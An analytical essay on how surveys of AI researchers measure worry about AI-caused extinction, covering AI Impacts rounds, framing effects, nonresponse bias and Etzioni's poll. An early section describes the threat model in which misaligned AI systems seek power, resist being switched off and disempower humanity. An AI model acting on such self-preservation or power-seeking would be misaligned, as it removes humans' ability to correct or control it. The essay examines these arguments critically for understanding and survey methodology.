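# Considered and unexamined opinions in counts of AI researchers on AI risk

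## What is being counted when AI researchers' opinions are counted?

Some AI researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, or a loss of human power that is about as permanent and severe. Others find the idea far-fetched, and many have no settled view. Several groups have tried to measure how common these views are. Katja Grace has led four large surveys since 2016, and explains their method in a *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that runs them. Other researchers have run smaller surveys, and open letters have collected signatures. People on both sides cite the totals as evidence, reasoning that those who build a technology should know whether it is dangerous.

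The totals count every researcher's answer equally, however much thought went into it. One researcher may have spent months on the arguments about extinction, while another, who works on speech recognition, may have first met the question on the survey form.

### The AI risk arguments

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) sets out a leading version of the argument, taken from Joe Carlsmith and covering the years up to 2070. The argument is that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on goals and plans, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. On this account, aligning these systems, so that they pursue what people want, will be much harder than making systems that merely look good enough to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and this power-seeking will grow until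 humans have no power left, a catastrophe comparable to extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the broader term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

The step about seeking power usually rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would seek the same means. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to run a warehouse will both fail at their jobs if somebody switches them off, so each has a reason to stay on. Each also has a reason to acquire money and computing power. Thorstad thinks people conflate three claims here: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument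 depends on the third claim, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish it. He points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, takes an intermediate position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds at least some truth in instrumental convergence, but suspects that it predicts little about an agent without some knowledge of the agent's final goals. He thinks it predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

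Thorstad and Tarsney have both plainly studied instrumental convergence, but many AI researchers have not. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Knowing the term is only a rough measure of whether someone has thought about the question, though. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, so at least some of those who did not know the term must have held something close to the view.

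### The choices behind a percentage

Anyone reporting what share of AI researchers are worried must first decide who counts as an AI researcher. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from six publication venues. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) covered only natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, and only people with at least two papers at that field's main venues in three years. By its count, 6,323 people met this rule, and 327 of them completed the survey. Field drew mostly on authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but added fellows of an AI safety programme, whom a publication rule might have missed.

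All of these rules are sensible, and they pick out different people. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His claim was about the staff of a few companies, and a survey of published authors cannot easily test it, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Grace and her co-authors think their latest round probably under-represents company researchers for this reason, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio noted in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

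Survey results can depend heavily on who is surveyed. In 2023 the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. People who came to a public event at Harvard University answered nearly the same question before the event began, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the gap likely reflects the audience's choice to attend, along with small differences in the question and the two years between the surveys. Researchers who answer a survey have also, to some degree, chosen to take part.

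Surveys also differ in the proposition they put to respondents. AI Impacts asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents said that nuclear war was too high a threshold and that they would have agreed with a milder wording. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all. Someone who was quite worried about AI could therefore have answered "disagree".

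For the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses within five years. Humanity would survive that, so a headline about "catastrophic risk" from that study has little to do with the AI risk arguments. Many prominent researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023. Its claim is that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it in good conscience.

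Questions that look like paraphrases of each other can get different answers. In the latest AI Impacts round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. But differences in wording may not explain all disagreement among researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

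Anyone counting opinions must also decide what counts as a position. AI Impacts asks for a number, so nearly everyone who answers has a position of some kind, but the counter must still decide how high the number has to be for a respondent to count as worried. In the latest round, according to Portfolio, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave them at least a 25% chance. Depending on the threshold, those answers can be described as showing that half or a quarter of AI researchers are worried.

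Michael and colleagues left out the neutral middle option because they wanted people to work out where they stood. Anyone with even a slight leaning was to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree". Those who truly could not judge could answer that the question was ill-posed, that they were insufficiently informed, or that they preferred not to say. These are no-position responses, a term that covers any answer, paper or person that states no view on the question.

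The percentage of researchers who agree with a statement depends on whether the total includes those who took no position. Michael and colleagues calculated their percentages only from respondents who chose a side, 36% of whom agreed with the statement about a nuclear-level catastrophe. No-position responses made up less than 20% of the answers to every question, so between 29% and 36% of all respondents agreed. When calculating correlations, Michael and colleagues instead placed the no-position responses halfway between agreement and disagreement. They concede that "insufficiently informed" may not lie between yes and no, but report that leaving such answers out made almost no difference to the correlations.

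The share of AI researchers who count as worried depends on who is included in the total. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey round and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake, and 1,489 people answered some version of the main extinction question. Of these, 51%, or about 760 people, gave at least a 10% chance. They make up less than 4% of everyone invited, but this doesn't show that only 4% of AI researchers are worried, since most of the other 96% never replied. Counting people who replied but had no view as if they had taken one side is the same error, and it is easier to miss.

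### Considered and unexamined opinions

A considered opinion is one formed after examining the main arguments for and against. Thorstad's opinion is considered and sceptical, so studying the arguments doesn't always lead to alarm. An unexamined opinion is one that a person holds or reports without examining those arguments. It may still be right. A researcher who has trained neural networks for fifteen years has an intuition for how they behave, and her quick answer may draw on that even if she has never read anything about AI risk.

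Suspending judgment means considering a question and taking neither side. To an observer, this can be hard to distinguish from never having considered the question. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it was that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to the news site Omni's article *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, one group replied that far too little is known to make an estimate. In a poll, these replies count as taking no position. Some may have come from people who had studied the question closely and remained unsure, and others from people who did not want to spend time on it.

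Considered and unexamined opinions are also hard to separate cleanly, because engagement (how far someone has read, thought about or worked on the arguments) comes in degrees. AI Impacts asks respondents how much thought they have given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human ...", with five answers from "very little" to "a great deal". The second-highest answer is explained as "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". The question is useful, but respondents are rating themselves, and social impacts include much more than extinction. A researcher who had thought hard about unemployment could honestly choose a high answer without having come across the argument about power-seeking.

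Let p be the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. "Most researchers who examined p think p" can be true even if the similar-sounding claim "most researchers think p" is false, because the researchers who examined p are only part of the profession, and possibly a small part.

A reader might want a count of all opinions or only of considered ones. A government that plans to regulate AI may want to know how the field will react. Unexamined opinions matter as much as any others for that purpose, since people often vote, sign letters and change jobs because of them. AI Impacts gives a reason of this kind for running its surveys. The answers show that some of those who work in AI worry about extinction, although people had often assumed that none did. Showing this doesn't require checking what the respondents have read.

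For somebody who wants to know whether p is *true*, a researcher's opinion is evidence only to the extent that the researcher would have been less likely to hold it if p were false. If a hundred mathematicians have heard of a new proof and fifteen have checked it, it makes sense to ask the fifteen. The comparison is imperfect because mathematicians may check a proof when they are asked to referee it, whereas people often take up AI risk because it already worries them.

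### A hundred researchers

The result of a count can depend a lot on which opinions are included. In an invented group of 100 AI researchers, 15 have studied the arguments and formed a considered opinion, 65 hold an unexamined opinion, and 20 have no view because they have never thought about it.

| | Worried | Not worried | No view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied the arguments | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
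| Unexamined opinion | 25 | 40 | 0 | 65 |
| Never considered the question | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 35 | 45 | 20 | 100 |

The 35 worried researchers are 35% of all 100 researchers and 44% of the 80 who have a view. Of the 15 who studied the arguments, 10 are worried, or 67%. A journalist could accurately write that only about a third of AI researchers are worried, and a campaigner could just as accurately write that two thirds of those who have studied the arguments are.

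Readers told that "only 35% are worried" may wrongly suppose that the other 65% are not worried, when 20 of those 65 people have no view. Among all 100 researchers, neither side has a majority. The 67% figure is based on 15 people, which is a small sample for a claim about how study affects opinion.

Researchers who have studied the arguments but remain undecided can also change the result. Suppose that 5 of the 20 researchers with no view are in this group. Including them brings the number who have studied the arguments to 20, of whom 10 are worried, so the 67% falls to 50%. The 35% and 44% do not change. Someone who prefers the 67% figure can still get it by counting only researchers who both studied the arguments and took a side.

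The table also doesn't show what the 15 researchers thought before they read the arguments. If 8 of the 10 worried researchers read them because they were already worried, the 67% mostly reflects who chose to read. If all 15 began as sceptics, the 67% means that reading the arguments changed the minds of 10 of them.

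## How do surveys mix considered and casual answers?

In the invented group of 100, the 20 researchers who had never considered the question reported no view. In real surveys, though, many people who have no opinion on a question make one up on the spot when asked. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, and the survey counts it the same as an answer that took months to reach.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

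The political scientist Philip Converse found this mix in interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960, in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times. He reports in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in one interview as in the previous one, when random answers would have given 10 in 20. Answers four years apart differed no more than answers two years apart, although they should have if people were changing their minds. For a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, Converse could reproduce the pattern of answers almost exactly by assuming that some people never changed their answer and everyone else answered at random. He estimated that less than a fifth of the public had a real and stable opinion on that question.

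Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that a vague question can lead a person with a steady opinion to give opposite answers on different days. Once he corrected for that kind of error, most people's opinions looked fairly stable. His objection matters for AI surveys too, because the phrase "severe disempowerment of the human species" is imprecise.

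For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues had interviewers ask people in and around Cincinnati whether the government should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. When the interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion or had thought about the matter, the share fell below a tenth.

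Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser report similar results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) for a real but obscure law, the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978. About three in ten people gave an opinion on it, but only about one in ten did when the interviewer mentioned that they might not have one. On better-known issues, offering "don't know" typically raised the share choosing it by about 20 percentage points, but the split among those who still took a side usually stayed about the same. A survey can therefore exaggerate how many people have views and still get the ratio between the views roughly right.

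People who made up these answers about a law they knew nothing about tended to fall back on a more general attitude, such as how much they trusted the government, so their answers weren't purely random. An AI researcher who has never thought about extinction could likewise answer from her general feeling about technology, or about the colleagues who keep warning about it. Her answer would then be much better evidence of that feeling than of whether the arguments for AI risk are sound.

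The one-third figure comes from asking people in Cincinnati about a law that didn't exist, so it may not hold for AI researchers answering questions about AI, a subject they know well. Still, the experiments show that a survey answer is weak evidence that the respondent had an opinion before being asked.

### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the group's latest survey round, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the mean answer to the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment was 18.3% and the median was 10%. In 2023, the 1,321 researchers who got that question gave a mean answer of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

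The median doubled while the mean rose by about two percentage points. A fairly small change of opinion could have produced the doubling, because people tend to answer questions like this in round numbers. If 49% of them say 10% or more and nearly everyone else says 5% or less, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if the first group grows to 51%.

The earlier rounds asked nearly the same questions, so the answers can be compared over eight years. Each date in this table is the year by which researchers, taken together, thought full automation had an even chance of happening.

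| Round | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s | not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

Respondents to the 2016 survey divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of human-level machine intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The survey also included an excerpt from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the dangers of highly advanced AI, and asked whether it pointed at an important problem. Anyone who answered that question had at least been shown one of the arguments, though reading a paragraph from one side is far less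 than examining the issue.

Grace describes in the AI Impacts FAQ how her team recruits respondents. The team writes to researchers who have published in five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, JMLR. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team pays respondents $50, and sends a notice before the invitation and several reminders after it. In 2022, the first emails brought in 8–9% of the people contacted, and the reminders raised this to about 17%.

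Before each launch, test respondents take the survey while saying aloud what they think the questions mean. This partly addresses Achen's worry about vagueness. It helps less with non-attitudes, because a person can understand a question and still have no opinion on it.

To cover more topics, the team shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of the sample. Most respondents therefore never saw the extinction question that critics cite, though the critics concluded from its small number of answers that most researchers had skipped it. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question.

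Each respondent gets one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version is about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit. The second is about the same outcome arising from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version. In a separate question, every respondent gives a probability for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes.

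Grace treats the versions as a check on each other. If one random group gives at least 5% for the next hundred years, researchers as a whole should give at least 5% for all time, since the longer period includes the shorter one. In 2023 the median was 5% for three of the four questions and 10% for the version about losing control.

Researchers asked about extinction through loss of control over AI gave a higher median probability than those asked about extinction through AI advances of any kind. The narrower outcome can't be more probable, because it is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction.

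### What the wording changes

The forecasts about jobs contain a much bigger anomaly of the same sort. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2024 round it was 56 years later, down from 69 in 2023 and about 105 in 2022. Grace and her co-authors say they don't know why the gap is so large, but suggest that the different definitions and ways of asking contribute.

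Just before they estimate when machines will be able to do everything, respondents on the occupations branch estimate when machines will take over particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher. Someone who has just pictured a robot performing surgery may well give a later date than someone whose question mentioned only "tasks".

The exact years also depend on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement calls. These choices affect the tasks date and the occupations date alike, so they probably explain little of the gap between them.

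A reader who sees only one of the two dates won't know there is a problem. The first summary of the 2022 round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, gave 36.6 years until machines could do every task. It mentioned that the occupations question had drawn much later dates in 2016, but the team had not yet analysed the 2022 answers.

A framing effect is a change in survey answers caused by a change of wording that shouldn't matter. Framing effects can plausibly be read as a sign of non-attitudes. A researcher who had already worked out a forecast could use it to answer whichever question she got, but a researcher without one has to build an answer from whatever the question brings to mind, and "every task" brings different things to mind from "every occupation".

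But people with considered opinions show framing effects as well. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some estimated the chance of a break. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break. The second group gave the higher probability, though the combination cannot be more likely than a break alone. The loss-of-control question may likewise supply a story that makes the outcome easier to imagine.

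Sometimes the wordings mean different things. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* first suspected framing effects in the extinction answers. After reading the full questions, the commenter noticed that one had a 100-year limit and the other had none, which accounted for some of the difference.

A person can also have a settled opinion without having a number in mind. Someone who has read a good deal and concluded that the danger is real but unlikely might write 3% on Monday and 10% on Friday, because they improvise the number each time they are asked.

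Framing effects are therefore some evidence of non-attitudes, but far from proof. It is no safer to infer considered opinions from stable answers. Grace correctly points out that the 5% median held across several wordings, but it would also hold if many people who had never thought about the question gave the same small round number however it was worded.

People turning a vague feeling into a probability can give very different numbers depending on how they are asked. Grace cites a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were lower by a factor of nearly a million. If AI researchers' answers were that flexible, 5% would mean very little.

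Grace doubts that people who answered 5% meant a tiny probability. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can't plausibly stand for a tiny fraction. She adds that, as far as she knows, the result has appeared only once. These are good reasons to think that most respondents didn't mean "practically zero", but they don't show that someone who wrote 5% would have defended it against 2% or 15%.

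Answers in the 2024 round vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites 1% at the 25th percentile, 10% at the median and 25% at the 75th percentile, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". That conclusion would be fair if each number were a considered estimate. If many are improvised, part of the spread is noise, and researchers may disagree less than they seem to.

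In the 2016 round, researchers judged how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, is broadly correct. The five options, from "quite likely" to "quite unlikely", got 12%, 17%, 21%, 24% and 26%. These figures are close to the 20% each that random answers would give, but researchers who had seriously considered the argument and disagreed could also produce them. The share who rated the argument "about even" or better was 51% in 2016 and 54% in 2022. This stability doesn't settle which explanation is right, because Converse also found stable totals while individuals switched sides. Asking the same researchers the same question twice, a few months apart, would be a better test.

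### Who replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 AI Impacts survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. Critics often complain that the AI Impacts surveys are too small and that too few of the invited people reply. Grace answers the complaint about size convincingly. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, which made it, as far as she could tell, the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. Because the team assigns questions at random, even a quarter of that number is plenty for estimating what *respondents* think.

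A large sample doesn't prevent nonresponse bias, which occurs when the people who reply to a survey think differently from those who don't. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and about 10% in the latest round. Grace replies that such rates are normal for surveys of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but about 10% could be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A survey with a normal response rate can still have nonresponse bias, however.

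A critic in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum thread about the 2023 results, objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. Somebody replied that the known differences in response between groups, such as academics and company researchers, were around 1.5 to 1. On that basis, if a survey reported that 40% of researchers were concerned, the true figure might be 30% or 50%.

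If a share s of respondents is worried, and worried people are k times as likely to reply as the rest, then the share of worried people among everyone invited is s / (s + k(1 − s)). In the latest round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, which would correspond to 41% of those invited if k = 1.5 and 26% if k = 3. Even a strong bias would leave a sizeable minority, but the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance would no longer hold.

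Grace gives several reasons to think that k is close to 1. The invitation doesn't mention risk, so most people can't decide whether to open the survey on that basis. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. They can see only three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped an extinction question had been among the least worried, the medians would still have been 5%.

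Her team also compared respondents with nonrespondents. In 2023 women replied at about 66% of the base rate, and those who replied tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But women were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia replied at 84% of the base rate and gave higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate would have made the results look less alarming. Sarma and colleagues mention another possible bias, towards researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

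These checks cover only traits that Grace's team could look up, which do not include nonrespondents' opinions of AI risk. In 2024 the team invited people who declined the survey to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them said they declined partly because they disliked the likely consequences of such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of many thousands are too few to support any estimate, but those two answers show that some sceptics stay away on purpose.

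Grace's strongest argument is that the 2023 median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Such respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about extinction. This is evidence against the charge that activists inflated the result, but it also confirms that the total includes many answers from people who had at most talked about the subject a few times.

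### Other ways of asking

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *Visions, values, voices* (2025). They asked an open question about what worried people, and Portfolio reports that only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern. This appears to contradict the 51% from AI Impacts.

In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed how much answers to open and closed questions can differ. When they asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, only about 2% named one of four issues that the researchers had picked because people rarely mentioned them. When other respondents were given those four issues as a list and could still name something else, about 60% chose one of the four. People answer an open question with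 what is already on their minds, but a closed question also gets answers about topics they might not have raised themselves.

A researcher could easily put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as her main worry, because misinformation is happening now. The AI Impacts answers fit this. In the latest round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Still, the 3% is evidence against the idea that half the profession is preoccupied with extinction. Many of the 51% may think about it only when a survey asks about it.

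O'Donovan's survey has a selection problem of its own. Grace notes that it had a 4% response rate, excluded about a fifth of completed questionnaires, and was not transparent about how it chose whom to invite. She has a stake in this because she is comparing it with her own survey, but a 4% response rate is low regardless.

In the survey of NLP researchers by Michael and colleagues, the no-position options accounted for up to a fifth of the answers to a question. On the AI Impacts extinction questions, a respondent with no view can only leave the box empty or make up a number, and very few leave it empty. The difference is roughly what one would expect from Schuman and Presser's experiments, though the two surveys also differ in subject and in who was invited. But when a survey offers no-position options, some people who lean one way will choose "insufficiently informed" because it takes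 less effort than deciding.

A survey can also ask about familiarity directly. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine learning researchers rated their familiarity with AI safety on a five-point scale, from "first time hearing of the concept" to having worked on it. On average, they reported moderate familiarity, and 68% wanted the field to prioritise AI safety more than it did. The survey defined AI safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone who had never heard of AI safety could read that definition and reasonably want more of it. Support for more safety research (72% in the latest AI Impacts survey) is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers accept the AI risk arguments.

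The most recent poll, by the technology news site Cybernews, questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, all of them had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, and preprints counted. This is a much looser requirement than having a paper at one of six leading venues. In the poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% said it was not plausible at all.

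Together, these answers make up nearly two thirds, but "somewhat plausible" commits a person to very little. Someone who answered 1% in the AI Impacts survey could choose it. In the same poll, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is about ten points either way, even if the sample is random.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the AI Impacts round of December 2024, 34% of researchers said a slower pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, while 34% said a faster pace would and 29% said the current one. Opinion may have changed in the nearly two eventful years between the surveys, but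 the samples and questions also changed, so the two results can't show by how much.

### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

A public argument broke out in 2016 over what a poll of AI researchers had shown. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought people took the danger of superintelligence far too seriously. He objected to surveys cited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, partly because some respondents came from small conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants he did not consider representative. So he polled a more distinguished group, the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He wrote to 193 of them, and 80 (41%) replied.

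Etzioni gave respondents Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two figures and reported that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He called his article *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*.

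Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence, not whether it was a threat, and had inferred their opinion about danger from the date. That inference assumes that a danger more than 25 years away is no danger. Many people who worry about AI risk would disagree, since the problem may take decades to solve. Dafoe and Russell also noted that one of the surveys Etzioni had criticised did ask about harm. More than half of its respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly for humanity.

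Etzioni had a point about who answers surveys, since people at a conference on artificial general intelligence have chosen the subject, while the AAAI fellows had not been picked for their interest in it. But the answers to his own question didn't distinguish a fellow who had studied the danger and dismissed it from one who had never thought about it, or from one who was very worried but expected a long wait. Russell was one of the fellows who answered "more than 25 years", so he was part of the 92.5% reported under Etzioni's headline.

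## Are researchers who have thought more about AI risk more worried?

Etzioni's poll recorded when the AAAI fellows expected superintelligence, but not how much they had thought about it. Two later surveys measured researchers' engagement as well as their opinions. In both, the more engaged researchers were somewhat more worried, but only on some questions.

### Time spent thinking

In 2023 AI Impacts asked survey respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report that 10.3% chose "a great deal", the highest of the five answers. They take this as a sign that the survey did not mainly attract people with an ideological interest in the future of AI. They report the other answers only in combined totals, with 621 people choosing one of the two lowest and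 1,113 choosing one of the two highest.

The most quotable comparison between these groups is almost certainly wrong. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little or very little. But another table gives the first group a median of 5%, and the median would have to be above 10% if the 71% figure were correct.

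The 71% doesn't fit the overall result either. About 1,030 of the 2,704 people who answered the question gave at least 10%. If the 71% were correct, the two groups in the table would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving fewer than 30 among the roughly 970 people in the middle.

The figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict. In the first table, people who had thought more were less hopeful, with 41% giving such outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 68% of those who had thought less. In the table of medians, they were more hopeful, with a median of 15% compared with 10%. Swapping the columns of the first table would resolve the conflict for good outcomes but not for bad ones. Both tables appear in the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) and in the journal version.

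The medians are more believable. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, both groups had a median of 5%. When the survey asked directly about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median was 9% among people who had thought more and 5% among people who had thought less.

The difference between 5% and 9% may be smaller than it looks, because so many respondents give round numbers. Among everyone who got the general version of the extinction question, the median was 5%, but 47% gave at least 10%. If the 9% median also comes from the general version, at most half of the people who had thought most gave 10% or more, which is at most three percentage points above the share for all respondents. The gap between them and the people who had thought least could be wider.

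Grace and colleagues also use the link between thought and worry to defend their survey. Karger's experiment suggested that researchers might give far lower probabilities if they first saw examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues reply that the respondents with the most practice in thinking about such risks gave higher numbers. This is some evidence against a huge drop, but weaker than it appeared when the 71% seemed to support it.

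### Knowing the vocabulary

Field's survey instead measured engagement by asking people whether they knew certain terms. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Ten were AI safety researchers, most from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the study.

Respondents rated their knowledge of four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety terms was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

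| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract describes the 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence. That is a mistake, since at least 37% knew more about the concept than its name.

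Researchers who don't know the term "instrumental convergence" can still be familiar with the idea. Of the same respondents, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation or had only heard of it. That term means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, which is roughly what most people who train neural networks do every day.

To measure opinion, Field wrote nine statements based on common objections from 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give average ratings.

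| Statement, shortened | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
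| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field then correlated knowledge of the terms with five of these opinions. A correlation of 0 means that two things have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means that one predicts the other perfectly.

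| Knowledge of | AIs will be tools | Risks are overstated | Can turn them off | Drives will emerge | Should be concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
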